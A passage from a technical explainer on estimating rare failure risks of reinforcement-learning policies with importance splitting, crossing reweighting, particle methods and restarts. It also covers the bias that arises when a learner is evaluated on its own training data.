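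Qⱼ = F₁ · F₂ · … · Fⱼ · V̄ⱼ.

A run must cross the next level before it can fail, so its chance of failure from its starting state is the expected value of a quantity that equals V at the state where it crosses, or zero if it never crosses. The average of this quantity over all the runs in stage j is Fⱼ · V̄ⱼ, so the expected value of Fⱼ · V̄ⱼ given the earlier stages is V̄ⱼ₋₁. The expected value of Qⱼ given the earlier stages is therefore Qⱼ₋₁, and the overall expected value of Q stays at p through every stage. At the last level every saved state is a failure, so V̄ is 1 and Q is the product of the fractions.

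The argument holds for any levels and any number of runs, provided the engineer fixes the levels before the runs that use them. Levels chosen from a separate pilot run meet this condition. The policy must also stay the same throughout, because otherwise V would change between stages.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Good levels are hard to guess in advance, so adaptive multilevel splitting sets them from the runs. The engineer chooses the importance function, the number of runs n, and the minimum number k of runs to replace at each step.

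1. Run n complete episodes and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Set the level Z to the k-th lowest of these maximum scores.
3. Retire every run whose maximum is at or below Z. Call the number of retired runs K.
4. Replace each retired run. Pick one of the survivors at random, copy it up to and including its first state with a score strictly above Z, and continue from there with new random numbers to the end of the episode.
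5. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by (n − K)/n.
6. Repeat from step 2 until Z passes a stopping level set in advance. Then multiply the running estimate by the fraction of the current n runs that ended in failure.

With k = 1 and no ties, each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n. If n is 400, reaching 0.0001 takes about 3,700 rounds and about 4,100 runs in total, most of which start partway through an episode. Under ideal conditions the relative error is about 15%, slightly lower than with the four fixed levels and 4,000 runs.

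In the idealised analysis by Bréhier and colleagues, reaching a relative error δ takes about [(ln p)² − ln p]/δ² runs, plus the work of sorting them. For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, that is about 9,400 runs, compared with a million for plain counting. For a failure probability of one in a billion, with the same δ, it is about 45,000 compared with 100 billion. They also found that k = 1 gives the lowest variance and requires the least computation when n is large, although a larger k lets several computers work on the replacements at the same time.

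### The unbiasedness theorem

Because the runs determine the levels, the proof for fixed levels doesn't apply directly. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that the adaptive estimate is still exactly unbiased, for any importance function, any number of runs and any k below n. The main conditions are:

- All runs follow one Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities that stay fixed.
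- Each copy continues from its parent's state according to the same chain, with independent randomness.
- Each level, and the decision to stop, depends only on what the runs did up to the point where they first passed that level.
- Runs that tie at the level retire together, and the multiplier uses the actual number retired.
- Every failure state scores above the stopping level, and the procedure is certain to end.

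The proof shows that one round leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged. Suppose there are four runs and two retire without having failed, because their scores stayed at or below Z. The two survivors have just passed Z in states with failure probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. The average failure probability over the four runs is (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.1. Replacing each retired run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor raises the expected average to 0.2, and the multiplier of 2/4 brings it back to 0.1.

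This reasoning treats a survivor's behavior after passing Z as still random, which is valid because Z was chosen using only the fact that the survivor passed it, not how the run ended. The estimate's conditional mean is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. A standard theorem on stopping martingales extends the result to a random number of rounds.

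If an engineer knows that one kind of dangerous run is under-represented, the program can copy such runs more often. The proof still holds as long as the program divides each run's weight by its expected number of copies.

### Ties and extinction

Ties arise naturally when time moves in steps. A copy may start from the state where its parent reached its maximum score and never go higher, so both runs have the same maximum. Bréhier and colleagues tested what happens when a program mishandles ties. They simulated a point that drifts downwards with random jumps and estimated its chance of reaching an upper barrier before a lower one, at two noise settings. The table gives averages over six million repetitions with n = 100 and k = 1.

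| Version | More noise | Less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithm | 3.597 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.205 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Retires exactly one run, even when several tie | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.40 × 10⁻¹² |
| Also lets copies start from a state exactly at the level | 3.257 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Retiring one run at a time made the estimate of the smaller probability nearly 90 times too low. The correct algorithm's average estimate of the larger probability was between 3.596 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.60 × 10⁻⁴, whether each repetition used 10 runs or 200. The time steps in this test were deliberately large, and smaller steps reduce the errors. An importance function with only a few possible values would also produce many ties, however small the steps.

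If all n runs tie for the lowest maximum, none survives to be copied. This is called extinction, and if no run has failed by then, that repetition's estimate is zero. The zero has to be included in the average. In another of Bréhier and colleagues' experiments, about 38% of repetitions returned zero, so discarding them would have made the average about 1.6 times too high. An unbiased variant avoids extinction by redrawing the step that crosses the level until it lands above the level, which wastes some simulation.

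### Versions that are only consistent

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows. A consistent estimate may still be wrong on average for any given number of runs. The first proofs for adaptive splitting established only that its estimates are consistent, not that they are correct on average.

Some versions still have only that guarantee. Suppose a driving simulator draws the weather, the road and all the other traffic at the start of an episode, and everything after that is deterministic. A copy restarted halfway would repeat its parent, so the engineer must instead draw new starting conditions that lead to a score above Z. This usually requires a Metropolis method, which makes a series of small random changes to the parent's conditions and rejects any that bring the score to Z or below. After a limited number of changes, the new conditions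 still resemble the old ones. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that this introduces a bias, which vanishes only as the number of changes grows.

A proof of consistency may also give little information about rare failures. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) proves that the mean squared error of the estimated probability is at most 6/n for n runs. With a million runs, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.0024, which is 24 times the new car's crash risk. The actual error should be far smaller, but the bound does not depend on how rare the failure is.

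### Choosing the importance function

Their large-sample formula is more informative. For k = 1 and a process that moves continuously, it gives

n × (relative error)² ≈ ln(1/p) + (2/p²) · ∫ Var(u) · u du,

where the integral runs from p to 1. Here u is the probability that an episode reaches a given level, and Var(u) is the variance of V among the states in which runs first reach that level. The first term is the ideal error, and the second is the price of an imperfect importance function. The second term is zero if all states with the same score are equally dangerous. If the standard deviation of V at each level is as large as its average, the second term is twice the first. The relative error with 400 runs is then about 26% instead of 15%.

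The ideal importance function is therefore V, or any function that ranks states in the same order. A safety critic is a learned estimate of V, so it is a natural choice. If the engineer freezes the critic before the runs begin, its errors increase the variance of the splitting estimate but do not bias it, because the theorem holds for any importance function.

In the adaptive method, only the order of the scores matters. A critic that halves every risk leads to the same levels, copies and estimate as a perfectly calibrated one, provided the stopping level is halved too. A critic that outputs exactly 0 for most states will cause ties.

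The critic may give a low score to a state just before the car crashes, so the program should assign every failed state a higher score than any non-failed state. This ensures that failures lie above the stopping level, as the theorem requires.

An engineer may also improve the critic between repetitions. Each repetition's estimate has mean p whatever the critic learned from earlier ones, so the average over a number of repetitions set in advance is unbiased. This result does not cover updating the critic during a repetition, because the scores could then depend on what the surviving runs did after passing the level.

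A poor importance function can add a lot of variance. Suppose that 1% of the cars reaching level 1 are on an icy road and have a 10% chance of crashing, and the others have no chance of crashing. The total risk is still 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001. But about 37% of the time, none of the 100 or so states saved at level 1 will be icy, and the estimate will be zero. The relative error is at least 100%, however many runs the engineer adds at the later levels. A critic that had learned that ice makes a crash more likely would rank the icy states higher, and the program would copy them more often.

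Bréhier and colleagues showed the same effect with a simulated particle that could cross between two valleys through an upper or lower channel. At one setting, the probability of crossing was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the score was the distance from the starting valley, about half of the repetitions that recorded a crossing used only the upper channel, and nearly half used only the lower.

When the score was the horizontal position, only about one such repetition in 2,000 went entirely through the upper channel. These gave estimates averaging about 10⁻⁶ and accounted for roughly four fifths of the overall mean. After four million repetitions, the confidence interval for the probability of crossing by the upper channel was about 100 times as wide as with the distance score. Both scores give an unbiased estimate, but with the horizontal score most repetitions give estimates that are too low.

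A further experiment suggests that the cause is the number of routes rather than the rarity of the event. Four scores performed about equally well when there was one route between two valleys, but one of them became much worse when there were two routes and the probability was similar. A good importance function should therefore keep the mix of routes to failure roughly the same from level to level. If half of the car's risk came from late braking, a score based only on overtaking would remove the late-braking runs from the sample.

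Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with several importance functions until the confidence intervals overlap. This check is meaningful because all correct versions have the same mean. They also suggest many independent repetitions with few runs each, since separate computers can do these in parallel.

### What the simulator must provide

Splitting needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, which rules out tests on real roads. The saved state must contain everything that affects the rest of the episode, including the other cars, the time left and any memory that the policy keeps from earlier steps. If the program restored the cars but reset the policy's memory, the result would be the risk for a policy whose memory had been erased mid-episode. If a simulator can't save its state, the program can store the random numbers of each run, replay them up to the split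 and then switch to new ones. This gives the same result but takes longer.

The run must also contain some randomness after the split. This can come from the policy's choice of actions, the behaviour of other drivers in the environment, or both. Simulators often save the state of their random-number generator with everything else. If so, the program has to give the generator a new seed after each copy, or every copy will repeat its parent's future exactly.

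Failure is usually binary, but the score must have intermediate values. If the score is 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, adaptive splitting reduces to counting crashes. All the safe runs tie at 0, so the algorithm discards them together and copies only crashed runs, and the estimate is the fraction of the original n episodes that crashed. Distance to the nearest vehicle, time to collision or a critic's output can provide the intermediate values.

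### Scores that take account of time

Sometimes the visible situation does not show how close a failure is, because the danger depends on timing. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a building with mains electricity and a backup battery. The system fails if the battery fails first and the mains then fails before the battery is repaired. A new battery lasts between 9.8 and 12 units of time, a repair takes at most 0.1, and the mains lasts at most 20.

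An ordinary importance function counts the events that separate the current situation from failure. At the start, the count is two, a battery failure and then a mains failure. But the time limits prevent a newly started system from failing this way, because the mains would have to fail within 12.1 time units, and a newly started mains supply always lasts longer. On the quickest possible route, the battery fails, is repaired and fails again at about time 19.6 or later, just before the mains fails at close to time 20.

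The method works backwards from the failure and records which combinations of remaining times could lead to it in one event, two events, and so on. A state's score then depends on both its timers and which components are working.

They tested it on a model with four components, in which a system failure requires seven component failures and three repairs in the right order. Plain simulation estimated the probability at about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, using 318 million runs over 30 hours. The table shows what each method achieved in 30 minutes. Depth is the number of events that the backward search covered.

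| Method | Runs | Estimate, with half-width of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 5,445,630 | (1.8 ± 3.6) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score without timers | 320,736 | (7.1 ± 7.0) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score with timers, depth 10 | 334,507 | (4.3 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score with timers, depth 22 | 151,576 | (11 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting without the timers was no more precise than plain counting here. Adding them made the interval five times narrower than with the ordinary score. The search to depth 22 did worse, and its interval missed the reference value, because it spent runs on levels it had created that did not matter for this failure. With only 50,000 runs per method, plain counting and ordinary splitting recorded no failures, while all five versions with timers gave estimates between 3.3 and 8.7 × 10⁻⁷. Dengler and colleagues say they designed the model to show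 the benefit of timers, so the gain on an ordinary driving simulator could be much smaller.

The method works less well when the simulator draws each timer's full length when the timer starts. Those draws may already guarantee that a run ends safely, in which case restarting it halfway doesn't help. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, therefore redraw the remaining time during the run, given how much has already passed. For example, if a battery's life is uniform between 9.8 and 12 and it has already lasted 11, its remaining life is uniform between 0 and 1. Redrawing it from that distribution leaves the overall probabilities unchanged. The score then reflects the most dangerous timing still possible.

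A driving simulator has the same problem if it sets at the start of a run when a pedestrian will step into the road. She would step out at the same second in every copy made before that moment. If the simulator redraws the time for each copy, given that she has not stepped out yet, the copies can differ.

The same work also uses the time left in the episode. If a failure needs at least five more seconds and the episode ends in three, the program can stop the run at once and count it as safe. This saves computing time without changing the estimate. In the 2026 paper's experiments, these changes made the estimates substantially more accurate. However, its theory shows that if the timers have no upper limit, the time-sensitive score equals the ordinary one once the simulator redraws the timers, because the events can then still happen in any order.

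## Splitting when the policy changes

Importance splitting assumes that the chance of failure from each state stays the same from one level to the next. That chance changes if the learner updates its policy between levels, or if an engineer starts a new policy from states that earlier policies reached. Such restarts are tempting because a training log may contain thousands of dangerous states that the new policy would seldom reach by itself.

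### Multiplying stages from different policies

In an example with another pair of driving policies, the danger level is a gap of less than one second to the vehicle ahead. The old policy reaches this level in 10% of episodes and then crashes with probability 0.2, so its risk is 0.02. The new policy reaches the level in 1% of episodes and then crashes with probability 0.05, so its risk is 0.0005.

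An engineer has 10,000 episodes from the old policy, about 1,000 of which reached the level. She restarts the new policy from the states saved at those crossings, and 5% of the restarts end in a crash. Multiplying the two fractions gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is ten times the new policy's risk and a quarter of the old policy's. This is the correct risk for a car that follows the old policy until the gap closes and the new policy afterwards, but she needs the risk for a car that follows the new policy throughout.

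With a frozen policy, the fraction of runs that reach a level multiplied by the average chance of failure from there has the same expected value at every level. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 under the old policy, and changing the policy at the level reduces it to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. More restarts from the level would only make the estimate of 0.005 more precise.

Updating the policy after every level repeats this effect with each update. Suppose there are four levels, a run passes each level with probability 0.1 under the first version of the policy, and each update halves that probability. The product is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.025 × 0.0125, or about 0.0000016, which is 64 times the last version's risk and one sixty-fourth of the first version's. If the updates depend on which runs survived, repeating the procedure would also produce different versions of the policy, so the product would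 not average out to the risk of one fixed sequence of policies.

The states in which the car crosses the level can change too. Suppose the old policy closes the gap quickly in 8% of episodes and slowly in 2%, while the new policy closes it quickly in 0.2% and slowly in 0.8%. The new policy crashes with probability 0.21 after a quick approach and 0.01 after a slow one. Its average crash probability is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05 over its own crossings, as before, but 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.17 over the old policy's crossings.

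Unweighted restarts would now give 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017, which is 34 times the true risk. Correcting only the chance of reaching the level would give 0.01 × 0.17 = 0.0017, still 3.4 times the true risk. The engineer therefore has to correct each crossing separately.

### Weighting the stored crossings

Let π be the target policy, πᵢ the logging policy of episode i, and T the step at which the episode first reaches the level. The weight of the crossing is

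rᵢ = [π(a₀ | s₀) / πᵢ(a₀ | s₀)] · … · [π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) / πᵢ(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1})].

This is the trajectory weight, cut off at the crossing. An episode that never reaches the level has rᵢ = 0. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Compute the weight of every stored crossing.
2. Add the weights and divide by n, the number of logged episodes, including those that never reached the level. The result, R, estimates how often the new policy would reach it.
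3. Draw m starting points from the stored crossings, with repetition, choosing each crossing with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Run the frozen new policy from each starting point, with new random numbers, until the episode ends. Multiply R by the fraction of these runs that fail.

In the example, a quick approach has weight 0.002/0.08 = 0.025 and a slow one has weight 0.008/0.02 = 0.4. The 10,000 old episodes contain about 800 quick and 200 slow approaches, with total weights of 20 and 80. R is therefore 100/10,000 = 0.01, and a fifth of the restarts begin from a quick approach. About 5% of all the restarts crash, so the estimated risk is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which is correct.

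To prove that the estimate is unbiased, hold the stored episodes fixed and let xᵢ be the state in which episode i crossed the level. A fresh run from xᵢ fails with probability V(xᵢ), so the average over the random draws and the fresh runs is

(r₁V(x₁) + r₂V(x₂) + … + rₙV(xₙ)) / n.

Now average over the stored episodes as well. Let h be a path from the start to the first crossing, and x(h) the state where it ends. The logging policy's probabilities cancel as they do for whole trajectories, so given the history before episode i,

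E[rᵢV(xᵢ) | Hᵢ₋₁] = Σ P(h | π) · V(x(h)).

If we group the paths by the state in which they end, the sum becomes Σ c(x) · V(x), where c(x) is the probability that an episode under the new policy first crosses the level in state x. This sum equals p(π) because an episode must cross the level before it can fail. The logging policies may again adapt to earlier episodes.

The proof rests on these premises:

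- The engineer chose the target policy and the level without using the stored paths. Freezing a learner that trained on those paths does not satisfy this.
- An episode cannot fail without first crossing the level.
- Each logging policy could have produced every path to the level from which the target might go on to fail.
- The log contains the true probability of each action up to the crossing and a count of all episodes, whose number did not depend on their outcomes. If the system deleted some crossings, the engineer must divide the remaining weights by their retention probabilities.
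- The simulator can restore the complete state at the crossing, and the environment has not changed since the old episodes.

If the policy has a memory, the memory saved at the crossing came from the old network, and the new network might have stored something different over the same trajectory. The engineer should feed the recorded observations and actions to the new network before the restart, so that it starts with the memory it would have built up itself.

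The support condition is weaker than for whole-trajectory weights, because it applies only to the part of the trajectory before the level is crossed. Suppose the new policy sometimes brakes so hard that the car skids, which no earlier policy did. Reweighting old crashes would miss this risk, but restarts can reveal it because the new policy controls the car after the crossing.

If there are further levels before failure, ordinary splitting can take over from the restarts without adding bias.

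### Cost compared with a new splitting run

The alternative is to freeze the new policy and rerun every stage. The table compares how much new simulation each method needs in the example to reach a relative error of about 10%.

| Method | New simulation | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting crashes | 200,000 episodes | 0.0005 |
| Splitting with the new policy throughout | 42,000 episodes from the start and 10,000 from the level | 0.0005 |
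| Weighted old crossings | 2,000 runs from the level | 0.0005 |
| Unweighted old crossings | 2,000 runs from the level | 0.017 |

A new splitting run takes a lot of simulation here because quick approaches account for 84% of the new policy's risk but occur in only 1 in 500 of its episodes, compared with 1 in 12.5 under the old policy. Adding a level before the danger level would reduce the simulation needed for a new run, but using the weighted crossings would still take much less.

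Most of the remaining error in the weighted estimate comes from the restarts, which contribute about 0.0095 to the squared relative error, compared with about 0.0009 from the stored crossings. More restarts would reduce the relative error, but not below about 3%, because they all begin from the same 1,000 crossings.

If the new policy learned from the old episodes, the engineer can run 10,000 fresh episodes with the old checkpoint. This restores the assumption that the target does not depend on the stored paths. The total of 12,000 runs is still less than a quarter of what the new splitting run needs.

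The advantage can disappear when the level takes many steps to reach. Suppose it lies 100 steps from the start and the squared action ratio averages 1.05 at each step, as in the earlier example of long trajectories. If the ratios are unrelated to whether an episode reaches the level, 10,000 old episodes estimate R no better than about 76 new ones. It is then better to freeze the policy and start again.

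Moving the level closer to the start shortens the product of ratios. With the level at step 30, the same differences would make the old episodes worth about 2,300 new ones instead of 76. The engineer can then use ordinary splitting from that level onward, but this requires more new simulation.

### Fleming–Viot particles in policy learning

Some learners use a method related to importance splitting to decide how to change the policy. A Fleming–Viot particle system runs many copies of a simulation, called particles, at once. Whenever one particle enters a region of ordinary states, it jumps to the current state of another. In *FVRL* (Mastropietro, Majewski and colleagues, 2022), each particle is a simulated queue of jobs waiting for a server, and the rare event is a full queue, which causes new jobs to be rejected.

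A queue with room for 40 jobs, an arrival rate of 0.7 and a service rate of 1 is full about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the time. This long-run share of time differs from the probability that one episode ends in failure, because filling once for an hour adds as much to it as filling sixty times for a minute each.

The estimate divides time into cycles. Choose a queue length J below which the queue is never full. A cycle begins when the queue drops to J − 1. It takes a time T₁ to climb back to J, and then a time T₂ to drop to J − 1 again. The share of time for which the queue is full is

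p(full) = ∫ φ(t) · P(T₂ > t) dt / E[T₁ + T₂],

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and φ(t) is the probability that the queue is full at time t after reaching J, given that it has not yet dropped below J. The numerator is the average time spent full per cycle, and the denominator is the average length of a cycle.

One ordinary simulation gives the cycle lengths and the distribution of T₂. The particles give φ(t), the fraction of them that are full at time t. A larger J requires a longer ordinary simulation, because the queue reaches J less often, while a smaller J requires more particles.

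This estimate is consistent, but dividing by an estimated cycle length generally makes it biased. For example, suppose the true average cycle length is 100 and the estimate is either 50 or 150, with equal probability. Even with an exact numerator, the result would be a third too high on average. The particle estimate of φ(t) also has an error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of particles.

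The accompanying paper, *Boosting reinforcement learning with sparse and rare rewards using Fleming-Viot particle systems* (Mastropietro, Majewski and colleagues, 2022), proves that both the probability estimate and the learner converge. In *On Synchronized Fleming-Viot Particle Systems*, Cérou, Guyader and Rousset (2019) study a variant that waits until a chosen number of particles have stopped before replacing them. They prove that the variant is consistent and that its error is approximately normal when there are many particles. These results are for a fixed process, so they do not cover a policy that changes while the particles are moving.

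The learner of Mastropietro and colleagues satisfies this restriction. Its policy accepts jobs up to a threshold, and it searches for the threshold with the lowest long-run cost. At each step, the learner estimates the relevant probability for the current threshold before changing it. Each estimate therefore applies to one specific policy, although the learner replaces that policy at the end of the step.

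Accuracy matters less here than in a risk assessment, because a biased estimate can still move the threshold in the right direction. The size of the learning step is the probability of being just below the threshold multiplied by the difference in future cost between accepting and rejecting a job. If the simulation never reaches the point just below the threshold, the estimated step is zero and learning stops. In one test, the best threshold was 24 and the learner started at 35. The particle method converged, while learning from ordinary simulation failed.

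Some old crossings in the queue example need no correction. Thresholds of 30 and 35 both accept every job while the queue is short, so a path from an empty queue to 20 jobs has the same probability under both policies, and its crossing weight is exactly 1. The engineer can reuse the stored path if the new threshold was chosen independently of that path, but must simulate what happens above 20 jobs with the new threshold.

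*Sample-efficient reinforcement learning for environments with rare high-reward states* (2024) extends the particle method to actor-critic learning, where one part of the learner chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their long-run value. The particles help estimate the critic. The method finds the region of ordinary states during an initial exploration instead of relying on prior knowledge. In the queue, if the region were chosen under an earlier policy, the formula would still hold as long as J stays below the new threshold, but the estimate could be less precise.

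### Restarts that make success more likely

Restarts can also help a learner find rare states without estimating how rare they are. In *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model-Free Stochastic Simulations*, Garcia, Bermolen and colleagues (2026) study random paths that tend to drift downwards but have to reach a height x. When a path falls to zero, the procedure restarts it at a random height between 0 and x. They calculate the probability that the restarted process reaches x within a given time budget.

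Brownian motion is a continuous random path. If it has downward drift μ, an ordinary run reaches height x with a probability that shrinks like e^(−2μx) as x grows. With restarts and a time budget B, the probability shrinks only like B · e^(−μx). This result uses restart heights drawn from the quasi-stationary distribution, which describes where a path tends to be if it has stayed between 0 and x for a long time. A large Fleming–Viot system approximates this distribution.

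With μ = 1, x = 10 and B = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ without restarts and 0.0045 with them. Reporting the restarted process's success rate as the original risk would overstate that risk by a factor of about two million. Even an unbiased estimate of that success rate would be wrong for the original risk, because the two are different quantities. Recovering the original risk also requires the probability that an ordinary run reaches each restart height.

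Garcia and colleagues aim to improve the evaluation of a fixed policy, so their restarts do not mix policies. They present restarts as an alternative to importance sampling, which they consider inapplicable when the environment's dynamics are unknown. That is a good objection to changing the environment's probabilities, but it does not apply to the crossing weights above, because only the policy changes there and the unknown dynamics cancel.

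Their results on parallel runs help determine how long a restart should last. For a random walk that steps up with probability 0.45 and down with probability 0.55, a successful climb to a distant height x takes about 10x steps. Dividing a total budget of 300x steps among up to 29 runs multiplies the chance of success by about the number of runs. With more than 30, each run has too little time, and the chance falls exponentially as x grows. An engineer who stops restarted cars before a typical crash has time to develop would underestimate the risk for the same reason.

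### Training from restored states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that restarts training episodes from an archive of states the learner visited earlier. RARE alternates between training and evaluation. During evaluation, it runs the current policy many times from every archived state and every ordinary starting state. It then estimates the regret, the gap between the current result and the best result it previously found for similar states. Later training concentrates on states with high regret, where the policy seems to have the most room to improve.

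One test is a simulated race in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. On an illustrative track, a standard learner reached the goal with probability 0.5, a method that restarts from seldom-visited states with probability 0.65, and RARE with probability 0.74. In the main experiments, the averages include only agents that ever reached the goal, so they do not show how well a new training run would do on average.

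The evaluations use fresh runs of a fixed policy, so if the number of runs is set in advance, the observed failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the policy's failure probability from each starting state. This holds even when the runs start from a restored state that an earlier policy found. Gros and colleagues report their final results from the ordinary starting states, so those results estimate the trained policy's performance on the original task.

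Their final evaluation is meant to estimate the probability of reaching the goal to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to compare 0.65 with 0.74 but far too coarse to measure the car's risk of 0.0005.

The archive cannot supply the missing precision. The method selects states that are new to the learner or whose predicted values seem wrong, then keeps a varied subset, so a high failure rate among those states does not show how often the policy reaches them from an ordinary start. To use these states as weighted crossings, the engineer would need their complete paths, the action probabilities, the number of episodes, and the chance that each crossing remained in the archive.

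Random exploration can also make the weights inefficient. During training, the car sometimes takes a random action, but the evaluated policy always takes the highest-rated action. Suppose the training policy departs from the evaluated policy with probability 0.05 at each step. About 8% of its 50-step paths contain no departure, and each has weight 13. The rest have weight zero, because the evaluated policy could not have produced them.

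Restored starts also distort the failure rate in the replay buffer. One version of RARE starts half of its episodes from the archive. If 30% of those episodes fail, compared with 1% of the others, the buffer's failure rate is 15.5%. That rate no longer estimates even the average risk over training, because that average assumes ordinary starts. The engineer can still use the other half of the episodes, since this version draws their starting states in the usual proportions. A second version also favours some ordinary starting states over others, so each episode would need a further weight for its start.

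Gros and colleagues describe state restoration as related to importance splitting but hard to compare with it, because splitting assumes knowledge of the state space. A more important difference for estimating risk is that splitting tracks the probability of reaching each restart state, which RARE does not need for choosing where the learner should practise.

The experiments with queues and race tracks do not test splitting from a live replay buffer against a known risk. The queue would suit such a test because a formula gives the exact share of time it is full at any threshold. A researcher could fix a target threshold, train a learner many times, and apply the crossing weights to the stored paths from each run. Comparing the exact value with the average estimate over all runs, including those that returned zero, would show whether the method is unbiased in practice.

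## Evaluating a learner on the data it was trained on

Engineers usually want to know the risk of the learner's current policy, and their largest source of evidence is the log it was trained on. The proof that reweighting is unbiased doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the target policy was chosen independently of the data. The resulting error can be as large as the risk, even when every importance weight is correct.

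### An estimate that is always zero

Suppose each episode consists of a single decision. The learner meets one of 1,000 equally likely situations and picks one of ten actions with equal probability. In ten of the situations, one action always fails, and nothing else ever fails. Ten of the 10,000 combinations therefore fail, so the risk is 0.001.

After 1,000 episodes, the learner drops every action it saw fail and chooses evenly among the remaining actions in that situation. The chance that the learner has met a particular failing combination is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. On average, about nine of the ten failing combinations remain, so the new policy's expected risk is about 0.0009.

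An engineer now reweights the 1,000 episodes to the new policy. Every recorded failure involves an action that the new policy never takes, so every failure has weight zero and the estimate is exactly zero in every repetition. The support condition holds because the old policy could take every action. The measured variance of the weighted failures is also zero, so the usual standard error is zero too and does not indicate a problem.

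A longer log does not fix this. The expected remaining risk is about 0.00037 after 10,000 episodes and about 0.00000005 after 100,000. The estimate is zero in both cases, so the relative error stays at 100% even though the absolute error shrinks.

### Where the proof fails

For a fixed target π, the logging policy's probabilities cancel, and the mean of one weighted term is

Σ P(τ | π) · Y(τ) = p(π).

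Here π is the same policy for every trajectory τ in the sum. But if the learner trains on episode i, a different trajectory in that episode could have produced a different policy. Suppose the logging policy is fixed, as in the example, and hold all the other episodes constant. Let π̂(τ) be the policy that training would produce if episode i had been τ. The mean of the term is then

Σ P(τ | π̂(τ)) · Y(τ).

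The logging probability still cancels, but each trajectory's probability in the sum now comes from a different policy, so the sum need not equal any one policy's failure probability. In the example, training on a failing trajectory always produces a policy that cannot repeat it, so every term is zero.

Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024) explain in *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling* that, given the new policy, the old samples no longer follow the distribution that produced them. For example, if the new policy still takes an action that can fail, the log cannot contain that failure, although 9.5% of all logs would. Montenegro and colleagues call the resulting error target bias.

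Adding fresh episodes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the engineer ran another 1,000 episodes with the new policy and averaged over all 2,000, the expected value of the estimate would be about 0.00045, half the true risk.

### Which way the error goes

Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that evaluating a learner on its training data overestimates its performance when the learner optimises that same estimate. Their theorem concerns expected reward, but it also applies to risk if each failure has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0.

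If a learner picks the policy with the lowest estimated risk on its log, that estimate is, on average, no higher than the policy's true risk. To see why, suppose the same logging policies produced a second log that the learner did not use. The chosen policy does not depend on the second log, so its estimate there averages to its true risk. The lowest estimate of any policy on the second log is no higher than the chosen policy's estimate there. Because the two logs have the same distribution, the lowest estimate has the same average on both, and on the learner's own log the lowest estimate is the chosen policy's.

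Learners usually take small steps along a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the estimated reward fastest, rather than finding the best policy for a log. Ying and colleagues show that even one small step causes overestimation, unless the estimated gradient is the same for every possible log. The estimated gradient is partly noise, and a step along that noise raises the estimated reward on the same log even if the policy is no better. In their derivation, the overestimate is approximately the step size multiplied by the total variance of the estimated gradient.

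The theorem covers only the quantity the learner optimises. Suppose the failing actions in the ten-action example are also the only ones that earn a reward, and the learner always repeats an action it has seen earn a reward. Each recorded failure then has weight 10, because the new policy takes that action every time instead of a tenth of the time. Reusing the training data therefore gives an average estimated risk of 0.01, about five times the true average of about 0.0019.

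Ying and colleagues measured the effect in MiniGrid, a set of small simulated mazes. They trained policies on 30 to 50 stored trajectories, then compared the reweighted estimate of reward with the true value over 50 repetitions. The table shows how much the estimate exceeded the true reward on average.

| Maze | Plain weights, 30 trajectories | Plain weights, 50 trajectories | Self-normalised, 30 trajectories | Self-normalised, 50 trajectories |
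|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 57% | 44% | 36% | 26% |
| 8 × 8 | 204% | 201% | 150% | 122% |
| 16 × 16 | 1,904% | 1,340% | 575% | 465% |

With 40 trajectories and plain weights, the figure for the largest maze was 8,062%, so these averages are very noisy. The estimates were still too high in every maze. Ying and colleagues reduced the error by penalising policies whose weights on the stored trajectories are far from 1. In the largest maze with 30 trajectories, this lowered the excess for plain weights from 1,904% to 43%. That may help training, but a 43% error is still large for an evaluation, and its size would be unknown in a real application.

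### Choosing among checkpoints

An engineer can make the same error without training on the test data. Suppose 50 checkpoints each have a true failure risk of 0.0001 per episode, and she tests each on 10,000 fresh episodes. Each checkpoint has a 0.37 probability of showing no failures, so about 18 of the 50 will show none, and the lowest estimate will almost certainly be zero.

Each of the 50 estimates is unbiased for a checkpoint chosen in advance. Reporting the lowest estimate introduces bias because the test results then determine which checkpoint she is evaluating. The argument with a second log applies here, with 50 policies to choose from and every weight equal to 1.

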